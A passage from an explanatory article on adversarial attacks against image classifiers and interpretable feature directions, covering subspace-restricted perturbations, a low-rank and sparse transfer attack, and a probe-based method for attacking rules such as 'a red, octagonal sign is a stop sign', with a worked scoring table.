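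The attack's success is also weak evidence of what the directions mean. For a bird classifier trained from scratch, the median perturbation length was 1.81 without a subspace, about 0.60 with a subspace learned from varied ImageNet photographs, and about 0.76 with one learned from celebrity faces. Faces have no beaks or wings, so most of the benefit probably comes from something more general. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks trained on natural images share low-level features. A subspace of smooth patterns that don't match any nameable feature could also make the search more efficient, as long as it contained enough of the gradient.

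*Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need* (ICML 2026) describes an attack that separates the features of several layers into a low-rank part, with a few dominant directions, and a sparse part, with localised details. The attack transferred better than earlier ones to other convolutional networks and transformers, including defended ones. The paper calls the dominant directions "semantic", but better transfer shows only that other networks are also sensitive to them.

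Defences built around single directions may also miss attacks that work differently. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that attackers could manipulate interactions between components non-linearly.

### Testing rules instead of classes

Directions with reliable names would allow a different kind of test. Before their traffic-sign experiments, Dankworth and colleagues had proposed attacking rules in a 2025 position paper. For a rule such as "a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign", they combine the outputs of the linear probes and the classifier into a score between 0 and 1 for how true the rule is, and the attack tries to lower it. One version of this score is

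1 − r·o·(1 − s),

where r, o and s are the confidences that the sign is red, octagonal and a stop sign.

| Case | r | o | s | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Attack changes only the class | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Attack also hides the colour | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.93 |

In the last case, the network misses the stop sign but doesn't break the rule, because it no longer detects red. The search therefore favours cases where the network detects the right properties but misclassifies the image. An ordinary attack doesn't separate these errors from those where the network gets the properties wrong.

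Dankworth and colleagues prove that every output that breaks such a rule also has the wrong class. They describe the rule-breaking outputs as a smaller search space and expect this to make the search more efficient. But when fewer outputs count as a success, the smallest successful perturbation stays the same size or gets larger, so the restriction may not make errors easier to find, though it does make them easier to interpret.

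Dankworth and colleagues also expect such errors to be especially useful for retraining, though their position paper contains no experiments. Because retraining could change the features that the probes depend on, they suggest freezing the earlier layers or retraining the network and the probes together.

The test is only as reliable as its probes. If a probe detects an octagon where there is none, the rule can appear broken even though the network classified the sign correctly. Probes for the same property can also disagree between layers, as in the attacks on the lemon, so a rule may fail in one layer and hold in another. A tester should check whether the rule also fails with probes in other layers before concluding that the network's reasoning is at fault.
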